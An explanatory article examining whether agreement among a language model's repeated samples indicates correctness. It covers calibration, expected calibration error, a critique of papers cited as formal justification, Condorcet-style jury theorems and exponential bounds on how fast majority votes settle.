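# Agreement among a language model's samples as evidence of correctness: the information-theoretic, Bayesian and uncertainty-quantification arguments

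## What does it mean to treat agreement among samples as evidence?

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. Users and researchers make use of this by asking a question ten or forty times, counting the final answers and trusting the most frequent one. Treating agreement as evidence means using that count to raise or lower one's confidence that the answer is correct. Developers also use the count to decide when a system should decline to answer or pass the question to a more expensive model. The underlying assumption, as Althoubi (2026) states it in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, is that independent samples disagree when a model is unsure, so agreement is evidence of correctness.

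### From tokens to an answer distribution

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens it has already produced, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ is then a product, which Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write in logarithmic form:

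$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

For a fixed prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. A *sample* is one response drawn at random from this distribution. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token at every step, so in principle it yields the same response each time.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. The model first computes a score $u_v$ for each token $v$, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

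$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{u_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{u_w/T}}$$

Changing the temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Take three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02; at $T = 2$ they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As $T$ approaches zero, the top candidate's probability approaches one, and at very high temperatures all candidates are about equally likely. Much of the older research on repeated sampling tuned the temperature by hand, which is no longer possible on many current systems. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a page of software documentation, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject a temperature setting, while Gemini silently ignores it. Researchers can still sample these models repeatedly, but only at the provider's chosen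 settings.

Counting whole responses would be useless, since two long responses almost never match word for word. What recurs is the final answer. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, split each response into a reasoning trace $z$ and an answer $a$, and add up the probability of every trace that ends in the same answer:

$$m(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} \pi(z, a \mid x)$$

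The *answer distribution* is the probability of each final answer the model can give to one prompt, summed over all the reasoning traces that lead to that answer. The *modal answer* is the one with the highest probability. There are far too many traces to compute these sums directly, but repeated sampling can estimate them.

Suppose a language model is asked this question ten times: "A cyclist rides 60 miles, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops?" Seven samples answer 25, two answer 40 and one answers 45. Some of the seven may compute 60 − 20 − 15 and others may place the second stop at mile 45 and subtract 20, but both count as the same answer. The samples that answer 40 don't subtract the last 15 miles, and the one that answers 45 gives the position of the second stop. The *agreement rate* is the share of samples that give the most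 common answer, here 7/10. The *majority vote* returns that answer, here 25. It doesn't require more than half the votes, so four out of ten win if no other answer has as many.

The agreement rate is an estimate, and with ten samples a rough one. If the model gave 25 with a probability of only one half, seven or more of the ten samples would still be 25 about 17 percent of the time. Taking more samples reduces only this kind of error. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) reports the counts for 200 samples of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The samples gave fifteen different answers. The most common answer, 1, was wrong but came up 124 times, an agreement rate of 62 percent. The answer 7 came up 21 times, and the correct answer, 601, came up once. More samples would not have corrected the vote, because it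 settles on the model's most probable answer whether or not that answer is right.

With the model and prompt fixed, the samples are statistically independent, meaning that one draw has no influence on the next. But they differ from independent witnesses because they all come from the same model, and a mistake built into the model can turn up in all of them.

The agreement rate looks only at the top answer. *Entropy* measures the spread of the whole distribution:

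$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a)$$

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the answers, not on which answer is correct. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and largest when all answers are equally likely. For the cycling example, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is about 1.16 bits. If the three samples outside the majority had given three different answers, the agreement rate would still be 0.7, but the entropy would rise to about 1.36 bits.

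Raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a single token's distribution, but it can lower the entropy of whole responses. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows this with a toy model that writes two tokens. The slightly more likely first token leads to a nearly even choice for the second, while the other first token makes the second almost certain. Lowering the temperature makes more responses start with the token that leads to the nearly even choice, and over part of the temperature range this raises the total entropy. The paper leaves open whether language models in actual use behave this way.

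### Self-consistency

The method owes its usual name to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, work from Google that appeared at a conference in 2023. The cycling question is one of their examples; greedy decoding got it wrong, with 40. Their procedure starts from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In place of greedy decoding they drew many samples. A simple parser took the number after the words "The answer is" from each one, and they returned the answer $a$ that maximises

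$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $a_i$ is the answer in sample $i$ and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. The method needs no extra training and no labelled data, which surely helped it spread. It does need answers that a program can compare, so that it fits numbers and multiple-choice letters far better than proofs.

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that agreement among samples indicates correctness because a hard problem usually has several valid routes to its one correct answer, whereas faulty reasoning goes wrong in different places and so leads to different answers. Their experiments supported this. In the best-known result, PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.5 percent of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K with greedy decoding and 74.4 percent with a vote over 40 samples.

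Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the response. With an adjustment for length, this gave 74.1 percent accuracy, no better than plain counting, because the adjusted probabilities were all close together. They concluded that the model could not distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions by this measure. Any information in the vote must therefore come mainly from how often an answer recurs rather than from how probable any single response is.

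Later models have gained much less from repeated sampling than the 18 points seen with that generation. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and accuracy rose from 98 percent with one sample to 99.6 percent with fifteen. The study is small, and it used a second model to pick the most consistent answer, whereas Wang and colleagues counted votes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used a plain vote on the American law school admission test and also found little benefit for the strongest models. Frontier models gave the same answer in all five samples on 92 to 97 percent of the official test's questions, and voting brought no significant gain. Small models were unanimous on only 35 to 45 percent of a larger set of questions, and voting added four to five points on that set.

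The term "self-consistency" can be misleading because it has more than one meaning. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) uses it for whether the answers a model gives in different contexts are compatible with one another.

### Calibration

To read an agreement rate of 0.7 as a 70 percent chance of being right is to assume calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence attached to the prediction. The confidence is perfectly calibrated if

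$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

If we make 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, we expect about 80 to be correct. We can only tell whether that confidence was too high by checking many predictions, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

The usual measure of the shortfall is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_k$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

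$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{|B_k|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k) \right|$$

Suppose a model answers 200 questions by majority vote, with the agreement rate as its confidence. The figures below are invented.

| Agreement rate | Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
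| 0.50 to 0.75 | 60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is (20 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.10 + 80 × 0.15) / 200 = 0.105. The agreement rate is always higher than the accuracy in this example, by about ten points on average. A low ECE does not by itself make a score useful. The vote here is right on 57 percent of the questions, so a program that gave every answer a confidence of 0.57 would have an ECE of zero but would not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

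### Three claims under one word

The claim that consistency indicates correctness can mean any of three things. The voting claim is that returning the most common answer is more accurate, on average across questions, than returning a single sample. The ranking claim is that answers with higher agreement rates are right more often than those with lower rates. The calibration claim is that the agreement rate equals the probability of being right.

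Voting over samples can improve accuracy even when the agreement rate is no help in ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct. Suppose a model's most common answer has probability 0.6 on every question and is correct on 80 percent of them, and the correct answer has probability 0.2 on the rest. A single sample is right 52 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a vote over many samples is right 80 percent of the time. But the agreement rate is the same on every question, so it can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the model always answers half the questions correctly, and on the other half gives one wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the correct one with probability 0.4. Agreement then separates correct majority answers from wrong ones perfectly, but voting lowers accuracy from 70 percent to 50.

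The calibration claim is the strongest of the three. If it holds, higher agreement means a higher chance of being right, which is the ranking claim. It also follows that voting cannot lower accuracy on average. On any question, the correct answer is at most as probable as the modal answer, so the accuracy of single samples is at most the average probability of the modal answer. Under calibration, that average equals the accuracy of the vote, given enough samples. The ranking claim does not imply the calibration claim. In the table above, accuracy rises from bin to bin, so the ranking claim holds, but the calibration claim fails.

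Wang and colleagues made all three claims in one paper. They reported accuracy gains and found that consistency was "highly correlated with accuracy" on GSM8K, which supports the ranking claim. In their conclusion they also claimed "improved calibration", which a correlation cannot establish. Inferring calibration from correlation is still common. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) credits self-consistency with "built-in calibration" because its confidence correlates with accuracy, although the paper also measures ECE.

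Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, treats the questions separately. Ding accepts the voting claim as well established and asks how well the agreement rate works as a confidence score, using data from 53 participants in a graduate computing course who drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. For ranking, the rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer (1 if two orderings match, 0 if they are unrelated) was positive but modest in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. Calibration was worse. On GPQA, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, the full GPT-4.1 model had an average agreement rate of 0.89, but its majority answer was right only 48 percent of the time, and the ECE was 0.41. Ding also cautions against reading the agreement rate as a probability, because a model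 picking at random would still give the most common answer at least about a quarter of the samples when there are four options, but close to none on the AIME, which has a thousand possible answers.

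## What do the papers cited as the formal justification show?

Ding's measurements leave open whether there is any theoretical reason to expect agreement and correctness to go together. In the related-work section of *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models with Self-Consistency-Based Hallucination Detection* (2025), Liu and Fang credit earlier researchers with the theoretical foundations of self-consistency, which they say provide "formal justification for using consistency as a proxy for factual correctness". They cite *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) for an information-theoretic perspective and *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) for Bayesian inference. For uncertainty quantification, the study of how far to trust a model's output, they cite *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation*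 (Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues, 2021) and *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023).

None of the four papers contains such a justification. Two of them measure the calibration of probabilities that a model computes in one pass. Another puts error bars on a program that grades translations. Only Duan and colleagues sample a language model's answers repeatedly, and they assume that agreement is a good sign instead of proving it. (Liu and Fang also state theorems of their own in an appendix, but those have to stand or fall by themselves.)

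The attribution may go back to a longer list of citations in *Integrative Decoding*, where Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) present a method for merging several sampled responses into one. They cite the same four papers in the same order, along with two more, but make a milder claim, that consistency among samples is a useful indicator for quantifying uncertainty. They mention neither information theory nor Bayes. Much of the surrounding list also matches, so borrowing is likely but not proven. The two papers missing from the later version are more relevant than most of those that remain. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, the entropy of a model's samples after grouping those with the same meaning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, measured how far a model's sampled long answers support one another. Even there, the link between uncertainty and varied answers is an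 assumption, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Calibration without repeated samples

Desai and Durrett studied whether BERT and RoBERTa, two language models with 110 million parameters each, give calibrated probabilities when fine-tuned as classifiers. Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples. The fine-tuned model computes a score for each of a few labels and converts the scores into probabilities in one pass, without writing an answer.

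They used three tasks: natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), paraphrase detection (deciding whether two sentences mean the same) and a commonsense task (choosing the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence). For each task they trained on one dataset, then tested on unseen examples from the same dataset (in-domain) and on examples from a different and usually much harder one (out-of-domain). RoBERTa's results, in percent and averaged over five training runs, were as follows.

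| Task | In-domain data | Accuracy | ECE | Out-of-domain data | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | SNLI | 91.2 | 1.9 | MNLI | 78.8 | 3.6 |
| Paraphrase | Quora Question Pairs | 91.1 | 2.3 | TwitterPPDB | 86.7 | 9.6 |
| Commonsense | SWAG | 82.5 | 1.8 | HellaSWAG | 41.7 | 11.9 |

An ECE of 1.9 here is 0.019 on the scale of the earlier examples. BERT's ECE was slightly worse in-domain, at 2.5 to 2.7, and ranged from 7.0 to 12.6 out-of-domain. These figures were good for their time. A small model without pre-training had an ECE of 40.4 on HellaSWAG.

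Desai and Durrett then tried two ways to improve calibration. One was temperature scaling, which applies the formula for sampling temperature to the classifier's scores. The value of $T$ that fits held-out data best is used to correct the confidence, and the top label stays the same. This reduced RoBERTa's in-domain ECE to between 0.76 and 0.88. On HellaSWAG, ECE fell only from 11.9 to 11.2, because $T$ had been fitted on SWAG. The best value was 1.10 for SWAG but 2.77 for HellaSWAG.

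Label smoothing trains a model to assign a probability of 0.9 to the correct label, instead of the usual 1, and to divide the remaining 0.1 among the wrong labels, which discourages extreme confidence. It improved RoBERTa's calibration on HellaSWAG, where ECE fell from 11.9 to 2.1, but worsened it on SWAG, where ECE rose from 1.8 to 8.8.

Desai and Durrett's paper does not appear to provide an information-theoretic foundation for treating agreement among samples as evidence of correctness. Its only information-theoretic quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which it uses only as the training loss for label smoothing. Desai and Durrett also didn't sample repeated answers. Doing so would have added little, because a classifier outputs its whole answer distribution at once, and a thousand draws from it would only give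 a noisy estimate of those probabilities.

The models that Jiang and colleagues tested do generate text, so their study is closer to the present use of language models. The main ones were T5 and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with further training on question-answering datasets; the smaller BART and GPT-2 served for comparison. For a multiple-choice question $X$, Jiang and colleagues computed the probability that the model would write out each option in the candidate set $\mathcal{I}(X)$. They took the most probable option $\hat{Y}$ as the answer, and its share of the total as the confidence:

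$$P_N(\hat{Y} \mid X) = \frac{P_{\text{LM}}(\hat{Y} \mid X)}{\sum_{Y' \in \mathcal{I}(X)} P_{\text{LM}}(Y' \mid X)}$$

They also used extractive questions, where the answer is a stretch of words in an accompanying passage. For these questions, the candidates were five stretches to which the model assigned high probability.

Jiang and colleagues asked whether these probabilities are calibrated, and their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". On the main multiple-choice test, the three-billion-parameter UnifiedQA was right 77 percent of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.095. On a harder collection of questions from many subjects, it was right 44 percent of the time, with an ECE of 0.222. Most confidences were close to 0 or 1. These figures are not comparable with those for RoBERTa, because Jiang and colleagues put every candidate answer into the bins, including the ones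 the model rejected. One of their examples asks which process has oxygen and sugar as its products. The model gave respiration a probability of 1.00 and photosynthesis, the right answer, 0.00. Samples from that distribution would almost all have agreed on the wrong answer.

Fine-tuning that pushes the score of the right option above the others by a set margin lowered the ECE from 0.095 to 0.057. Adding temperature scaling, paraphrased options and a few sentences from Wikipedia lowered it to 0.044, while accuracy fell from 76.9 to 74.8 percent. On extractive questions, the best combination lowered the ECE only from 0.114 to 0.104. The larger model, with eleven billion parameters, was better calibrated before any of these changes, with an ECE of 0.067, and ended at 0.032.

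The paraphrasing deserves a closer look, because it is the nearest thing in either paper to pooling evidence. Jiang and colleagues suspected that a model may give a correct option low probability merely because of its wording. In their example a man named Addison has practised for months for his driving exam, and the question is how to describe him. The correct option, "devoted", had a probability of 0.04; its paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94. To get around this, they translated each option into German and back in many ways, kept the five most frequent distinct wordings, and added up their probabilities:

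$$P(Y') = \sum_{Q \in \text{para}(Y')} P_{\text{LM}}(Q \mid X)$$

They then normalised over the options as before. (The example also lists "dedication" at 0.39 and "commitment" at 0.11. The four numbers add up to 1.48, so they can't belong to a single distribution; presumably they put each wording among the options in turn.) By itself the method lowered the ECE from 0.057 to 0.051, and using more than ten paraphrases added little.

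This sum resembles the one that defines the answer distribution, but a translation program produces the different wordings, and the model's probability for each is computed rather than estimated from a count. No samples are drawn, so there is no agreement to measure. The sum is also not Bayesian inference, which starts from a hypothesis's prior probability and revises it according to how likely each new observation would be if the hypothesis were true. The paraphrases are not observations, and adding up the probabilities of several wordings of one answer does not revise the probability of any hypothesis.

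Jiang and colleagues left out free-form questions because they found the answers too hard to mark when a correct answer can be paraphrased. Their results therefore cover only questions with a list of candidate answers fixed beforehand. Neither they nor Desai and Durrett sampled a model's answers repeatedly or proved a theorem about agreement.

### Spread among repeated runs

The repeated outputs that Glushkova and colleagues compare are quality scores from COMET, a neural network that grades translations. COMET gives a single number with no indication of how far off it might be. To get a range, they either ran the network 100 times, switching off a random tenth of the units in the affected layers on each run (a technique called Monte Carlo dropout), or trained five copies separately. They treated the resulting scores as draws from a normal distribution and calculated a confidence interval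 from its width. In one example, human graders gave a clumsy Russian translation −0.815, while COMET gave it 0.586. The repeated runs averaged 0.149, with a 95 percent interval from −0.92 to 1.22, which was wide enough to include the human grade.

The uncertainty here belongs to the grader. Glushkova and colleagues themselves contrast their aim with estimating the uncertainty of the translation system. Their work has a lesson for agreement all the same. The raw spread of the scores depended on such things as the dropout rate, the number of runs and the language pair, so they had to rescale it:

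$$\sigma^2_{\text{calib}} = \alpha \sigma^2 + \beta$$

They could not work out from the runs alone how large an error a given spread implied, so they fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on translations that people had already graded. With this correction, the calibration error across nine language pairs was between 0.011 and 0.026, compared with 0.028 to 0.090 for a baseline that gave every translation an interval of the same width. The correlation between the spread and the actual error was still mostly weak, from 0.02 to 0.48.

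That leaves Duan and colleagues, whose method does concern a language model's own answers. For each question they took one answer by greedy decoding and marked it right or wrong by its word overlap with a reference answer. Then they drew five or ten further samples at temperature 0.5 to judge how uncertain the model was. Their sentence-level score for sample $s_j$ is

$$E(s_j) = -\log\Big( p(s_j \mid x) + \frac{1}{t} \sum_{k \neq j} g(s_j, s_k)\, p(s_k \mid x) \Big)$$

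where $g$ is the similarity in meaning between two samples, from 0 to 1, as computed by a separate model. The score for the question is the average over its samples, and lower means more certain. With $t$ set to 0.001, the similarity term has a thousand times the weight of the sample's own probability, so agreement dominates. Suppose three samples each have probability 0.2. If all three mean the same, the average is about −6.0. If one of them has nothing in common with the other two, it rises to about −3.0.

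Duan and colleagues lower the uncertainty when samples agree because of an "intuitive assumption" that a sentence is more convincing when other sampled sentences are consistent with it. They give no proof, and the formula has no term for the truth of the answer. They support the method with experiments that measure the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On two question sets and four instruction-tuned models (models with further training to follow requests), their full method averaged 0.724, compared with 0.653 for semantic entropy and 0.675 for a score that averages the samples' log-probabilities without comparing the samples with each other. On medical questions the full method ranged from 0.60 to 0.72.

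This is respectable evidence for the ranking claim, at least for models of that generation, but not for the calibration claim. Zhang and colleagues likewise aim to rank responses by reliability and treat calibration as a separate line of research. A score of −3.0 is not a probability, and doubling every score or adding ten to each would not change the AUROC.

### From calibration to agreement

Calibration studies can still be part of an argument for trusting agreement, but somebody has to supply the rest. The desired conclusion is the calibration claim. Getting there takes three premises:

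1. The frequencies among the samples are good estimates of the answer distribution.
2. The answer distribution, with answers grouped by meaning, is calibrated.
3. The calibration holds for the questions at hand.

Only the premise about estimation can be proved mathematically. If an answer has probability $m$, its share among $k$ independent samples has expected value $m$ and standard error $\sqrt{m(1-m)/k}$. For $m = 0.7$, the standard error is about 0.14 with ten samples and 0.07 with forty.

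However, the agreement rate is the share of whichever answer leads after the count, which favours answers that chance has helped. Suppose a model gives two answers with probability one half each. The leading answer's share averages 0.62 over ten samples and 0.56 over forty. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the leading answer on such questions is right half the time, so with ten samples the agreement rate overstates the chance of being right by an average of twelve percentage points. So even when the answer distribution is calibrated, the agreement rate from a small number of samples is not exactly calibrated. Stopping as soon as the count looks decisive adds more bias, and statisticians are still working on this problem. *CITE* (2026) is about inference for self-consistency that stays valid whenever sampling stops.

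The older results fall short when answers are grouped by meaning. Desai and Durrett tested the probability of a label, and Jiang and colleagues tested the probability of a given string of words. In both cases the model did no reasoning before the answer. When a model reasons first, an answer's probability after one trace can differ widely from its probability in the answer distribution. In the cycling question, a sample that has worked out 60 − 20 = 40 will almost certainly answer 40, so the probability of that answer given the trace is close to one. Yet only two of the ten samples gave 40, so its probability in the answer distribution is nearer to 0.2. Most of the uncertainty lies in which trace the model writes. A test of the probabilities at the final token would miss that uncertainty, and a test of answers given without reasoning would measure a different distribution.

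*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, Apple, 2025) supplies the definition of calibration that the argument needs. A function $B$ assigns every response to a class, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" fall in the same class. Each class then counts as one answer in the answer distribution. Confidence is the probability of the most probable class, and calibration means that this confidence matches how often that class is correct. When $B$ groups responses by final answer, the agreement rate estimates this confidence.

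Nakkiran and colleagues point out that calibration of next-token probabilities doesn't directly capture calibration over meanings. They also cite Desai and Durrett, as evidence that next-token probabilities are typically calibrated in base models, which are trained only to predict text. That is much closer to the older paper's subject, although its classifiers were fine-tuned and so were not base models either. Calibration over meanings has to be tested by experiment. Nakkiran and colleagues found it in base models that answered directly, and found that both instruction tuning and chain-of-thought reasoning tend to break it. People now normally use self-consistency with both.

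Calibration depends on the questions as well as the model. In Desai and Durrett's table, the same trained RoBERTa has an ECE of 1.8 on SWAG and 11.9 on HellaSWAG. Jiang and colleagues had the same problem when they applied a temperature learned on one group of datasets to another. The learned temperature was 1.35, but the right value for the test questions was 1.13, so the correction turned an overconfident model into an underconfident one.

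An agreement rate can also be calibrated over a whole question set but not on parts of it. Suppose a model has an agreement rate of 0.9 on every question, and answers all of the easy half and 80 percent of the hard half correctly. Its overall accuracy is 90 percent, so it is perfectly calibrated on average. But a user who asks only hard questions will get wrong answers 20 percent of the time, twice as often as the agreement rate suggests.

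Recent measurements suggest that this worry is practical. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tests whether agreement can still separate right answers from wrong ones when confidence is at least 0.95. Agreement did little or no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. More than 68 percent of one class of errors by instruction-tuned models persisted across ten new samples. An acceptable ECE averaged over all confidence levels could conceal this.

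## What does a majority vote converge to?

The simplest argument for trusting agreement comes from the mathematics of voting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet studied how likely a majority of jurors is to reach the right verdict. The modern version of his theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, with $p$ above one half (competence), and that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is (independence). Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches one.

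With $p = 0.6$, a majority of three voters is right 65 percent of the time, a majority of eleven 75 percent, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles at $p$ by the law of large numbers, so the correct option ends up with the majority when $p$ is more than one half. By the same reasoning, the wrong option ends up with the majority when $p$ is less than one half. With $p = 0.4$, a majority of 101 voters is right only 2 percent of the time.

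Most questions people ask a language model have more than two possible answers. List and Goodin (2001) extended the jury theorem to any number of options, as Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems*, a book chapter with the same title as the encyclopedia entry. The extension requires each voter to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. The correct option can have a probability below one half. For example, 0.3 is enough if no wrong option has more than 0.2. In a large enough group, the most common answer is then almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann only conjecture that accuracy also rises steadily with group size when there are more than two options. *Slim-SC* (2025), a paper on making self-consistency more efficient, applies the same condition to language models.

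### Independence is easy, competence is not

A language model's samples on one fixed prompt are independent by construction, whereas independence is usually the doubtful assumption for human jurors, who talk to each other and watch the same witnesses. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) lists exceptions such as samples that branch from a shared stretch of reasoning and collections that pool samples from different prompts.

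The remaining condition is competence, which for a fixed prompt means that the correct answer is the modal answer. Whether this holds is more or less what the user wanted to find out, and the theorem can't establish it. Without competence, independence guarantees only that the vote converges to the modal answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the same difficulty for human voters. Independence is plausible if we fix the specific problem, but competence is not, because some problems mislead most people. Averaging over many problems makes competence plausible but violates independence, since a misleading problem tends to mislead voters together. Their theorem keeps the problem fixed and weakens competence to a tendency. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common across problems as one of 0.3, and one of 0.6 at least as common as one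 of 0.4. Larger groups then do better on average, but their accuracy approaches a limit below one unless competence exceeds one half on every problem.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer has probability 0.7 on 60 percent of them and 0.3 on the rest. A single sample is right 54 percent of the time. A vote over very many samples is right 60 percent of the time, because the correct answer has probability above 0.5 on 60 percent of the questions. Voting can also lower accuracy, as it did in the earlier example, where the correct answer had probability 0.4 on some questions and there were none at 0.6 to offset them.

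### How fast the vote settles

For one prompt, let $u$ be the probability of the correct answer and $v$ that of the most likely wrong answer, with $u > v$. The difference $u - v$ is the *margin*. Each sample gets a score $D_i$ of $+1$ if it has the correct answer, $-1$ if it has that wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The wrong answer ties or beats the correct one only if the total $S_n = D_1 + \dots + D_n$ is zero or less.

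To bound the probability of that event, take any $t > 0$. The quantity $e^{-tS_n}$ is at least 1 whenever $S_n \le 0$, and it is never negative, so its expected value is at least the probability that $S_n \le 0$. Because the samples are independent, the expected value is a product of $n$ identical factors:

$$\mathbb{P}(S_n \le 0) \le \left( u e^{-t} + v e^{t} + 1 - u - v \right)^n$$

This holds for every positive $t$, so we may choose the $t$ that makes the right-hand side smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^t = \sqrt{u/v}$. The first two terms in the bracket then both equal $\sqrt{uv}$, and the bracket becomes

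$$1 - u - v + 2\sqrt{uv} = 1 - (\sqrt{u} - \sqrt{v})^2.$$

The result is an exponential bound:

$$\mathbb{P}(S_n \le 0) \le e^{-nI}, \qquad I = -\log\left(1 - (\sqrt{u} - \sqrt{v})^2\right)$$

If there are several wrong answers, the bound is the sum of one such term for each, and the term for the most probable wrong answer shrinks most slowly. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) prove this bound in *Certified Self-Consistency* and show that the exponent is exact, meaning that for large $n$ the error shrinks at the rate $I$ and no faster.

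| $u$ | $v$ | Margin | $I$ | Samples until $e^{-nI}$ is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.1134 | 41 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0072 | 640 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0272 | 170 |

Forty samples, the number Wang and colleagues used for their best-known result, are more than enough when the leading answer has probability 0.6 and its rival 0.2, but far too few for a guarantee when the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. The bound is somewhat pessimistic. In the first two rows, the true chance that the rival ties or leads after the listed number of samples is between 0.001 and 0.002.

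The last two rows have the same margin but need very different numbers of samples. When the two leading answers are both fairly rare, most samples match neither and add no noise to the comparison. A simpler bound that uses only the margin, $e^{-n(u-v)^2/2}$, gives 922 samples in both cases.

Feng, Alonso and Odonnat compared this theory with real models in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025; ICML 2026). They used 100 samples to estimate $(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2$ for the two most probable answers to each question, then measured how quickly votes settled on the modal answer. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the estimates and measured speeds had correlations of 0.86 to 1.00, and the votes settled about 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as predicted. The theory describes well how fast a vote finds the modal answer, but it doesn't address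 whether that answer is correct.

### When a wrong answer leads

Now suppose the correct answer has probability 0.40, one wrong answer has probability 0.45, and the remaining 0.15 is spread over other answers. A single sample is right 40 percent of the time, but a vote over 100 samples, with ties broken by a coin toss, is right about 29 percent of the time, and a vote over 1,000 about 4 percent. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, state the general result that when some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the vote is right with probability at most $e^{-nI}$, with the same formula for $I$. Here $I$ is about 0.0015, so the bound guarantees that this probability is below 1 percent after about 3,130 samples.

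If one answer appears in 45 percent of the samples and another in 40 percent, the first answer's lead becomes more secure as more samples are drawn. The counts would look the same whether that answer was correct or wrong, so a user can't determine which it is from the counts alone, however many samples there are.

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate what sampling can repair from what it can't. Let an answer have probability $p$ and a share $\hat{p}$ among $n$ samples, and let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If we treat $\hat{p}$ as our confidence in the answer, its average squared error is

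$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{p} - c)^2\right] = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (p - c)^2.$$

The term with $n$ in it is the sampling error (Zhou and colleagues call it estimation error), which shrinks as samples accumulate. The other term, the model error, stays the same. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to one AIME problem in 62 percent of 200 samples. If the model's true probability of giving that answer is 0.62, the model error is 0.384. The sampling error is 0.024 with ten samples and 0.001 with 200, so the extra 190 samples reduce the total only from 0.408 to 0.386.

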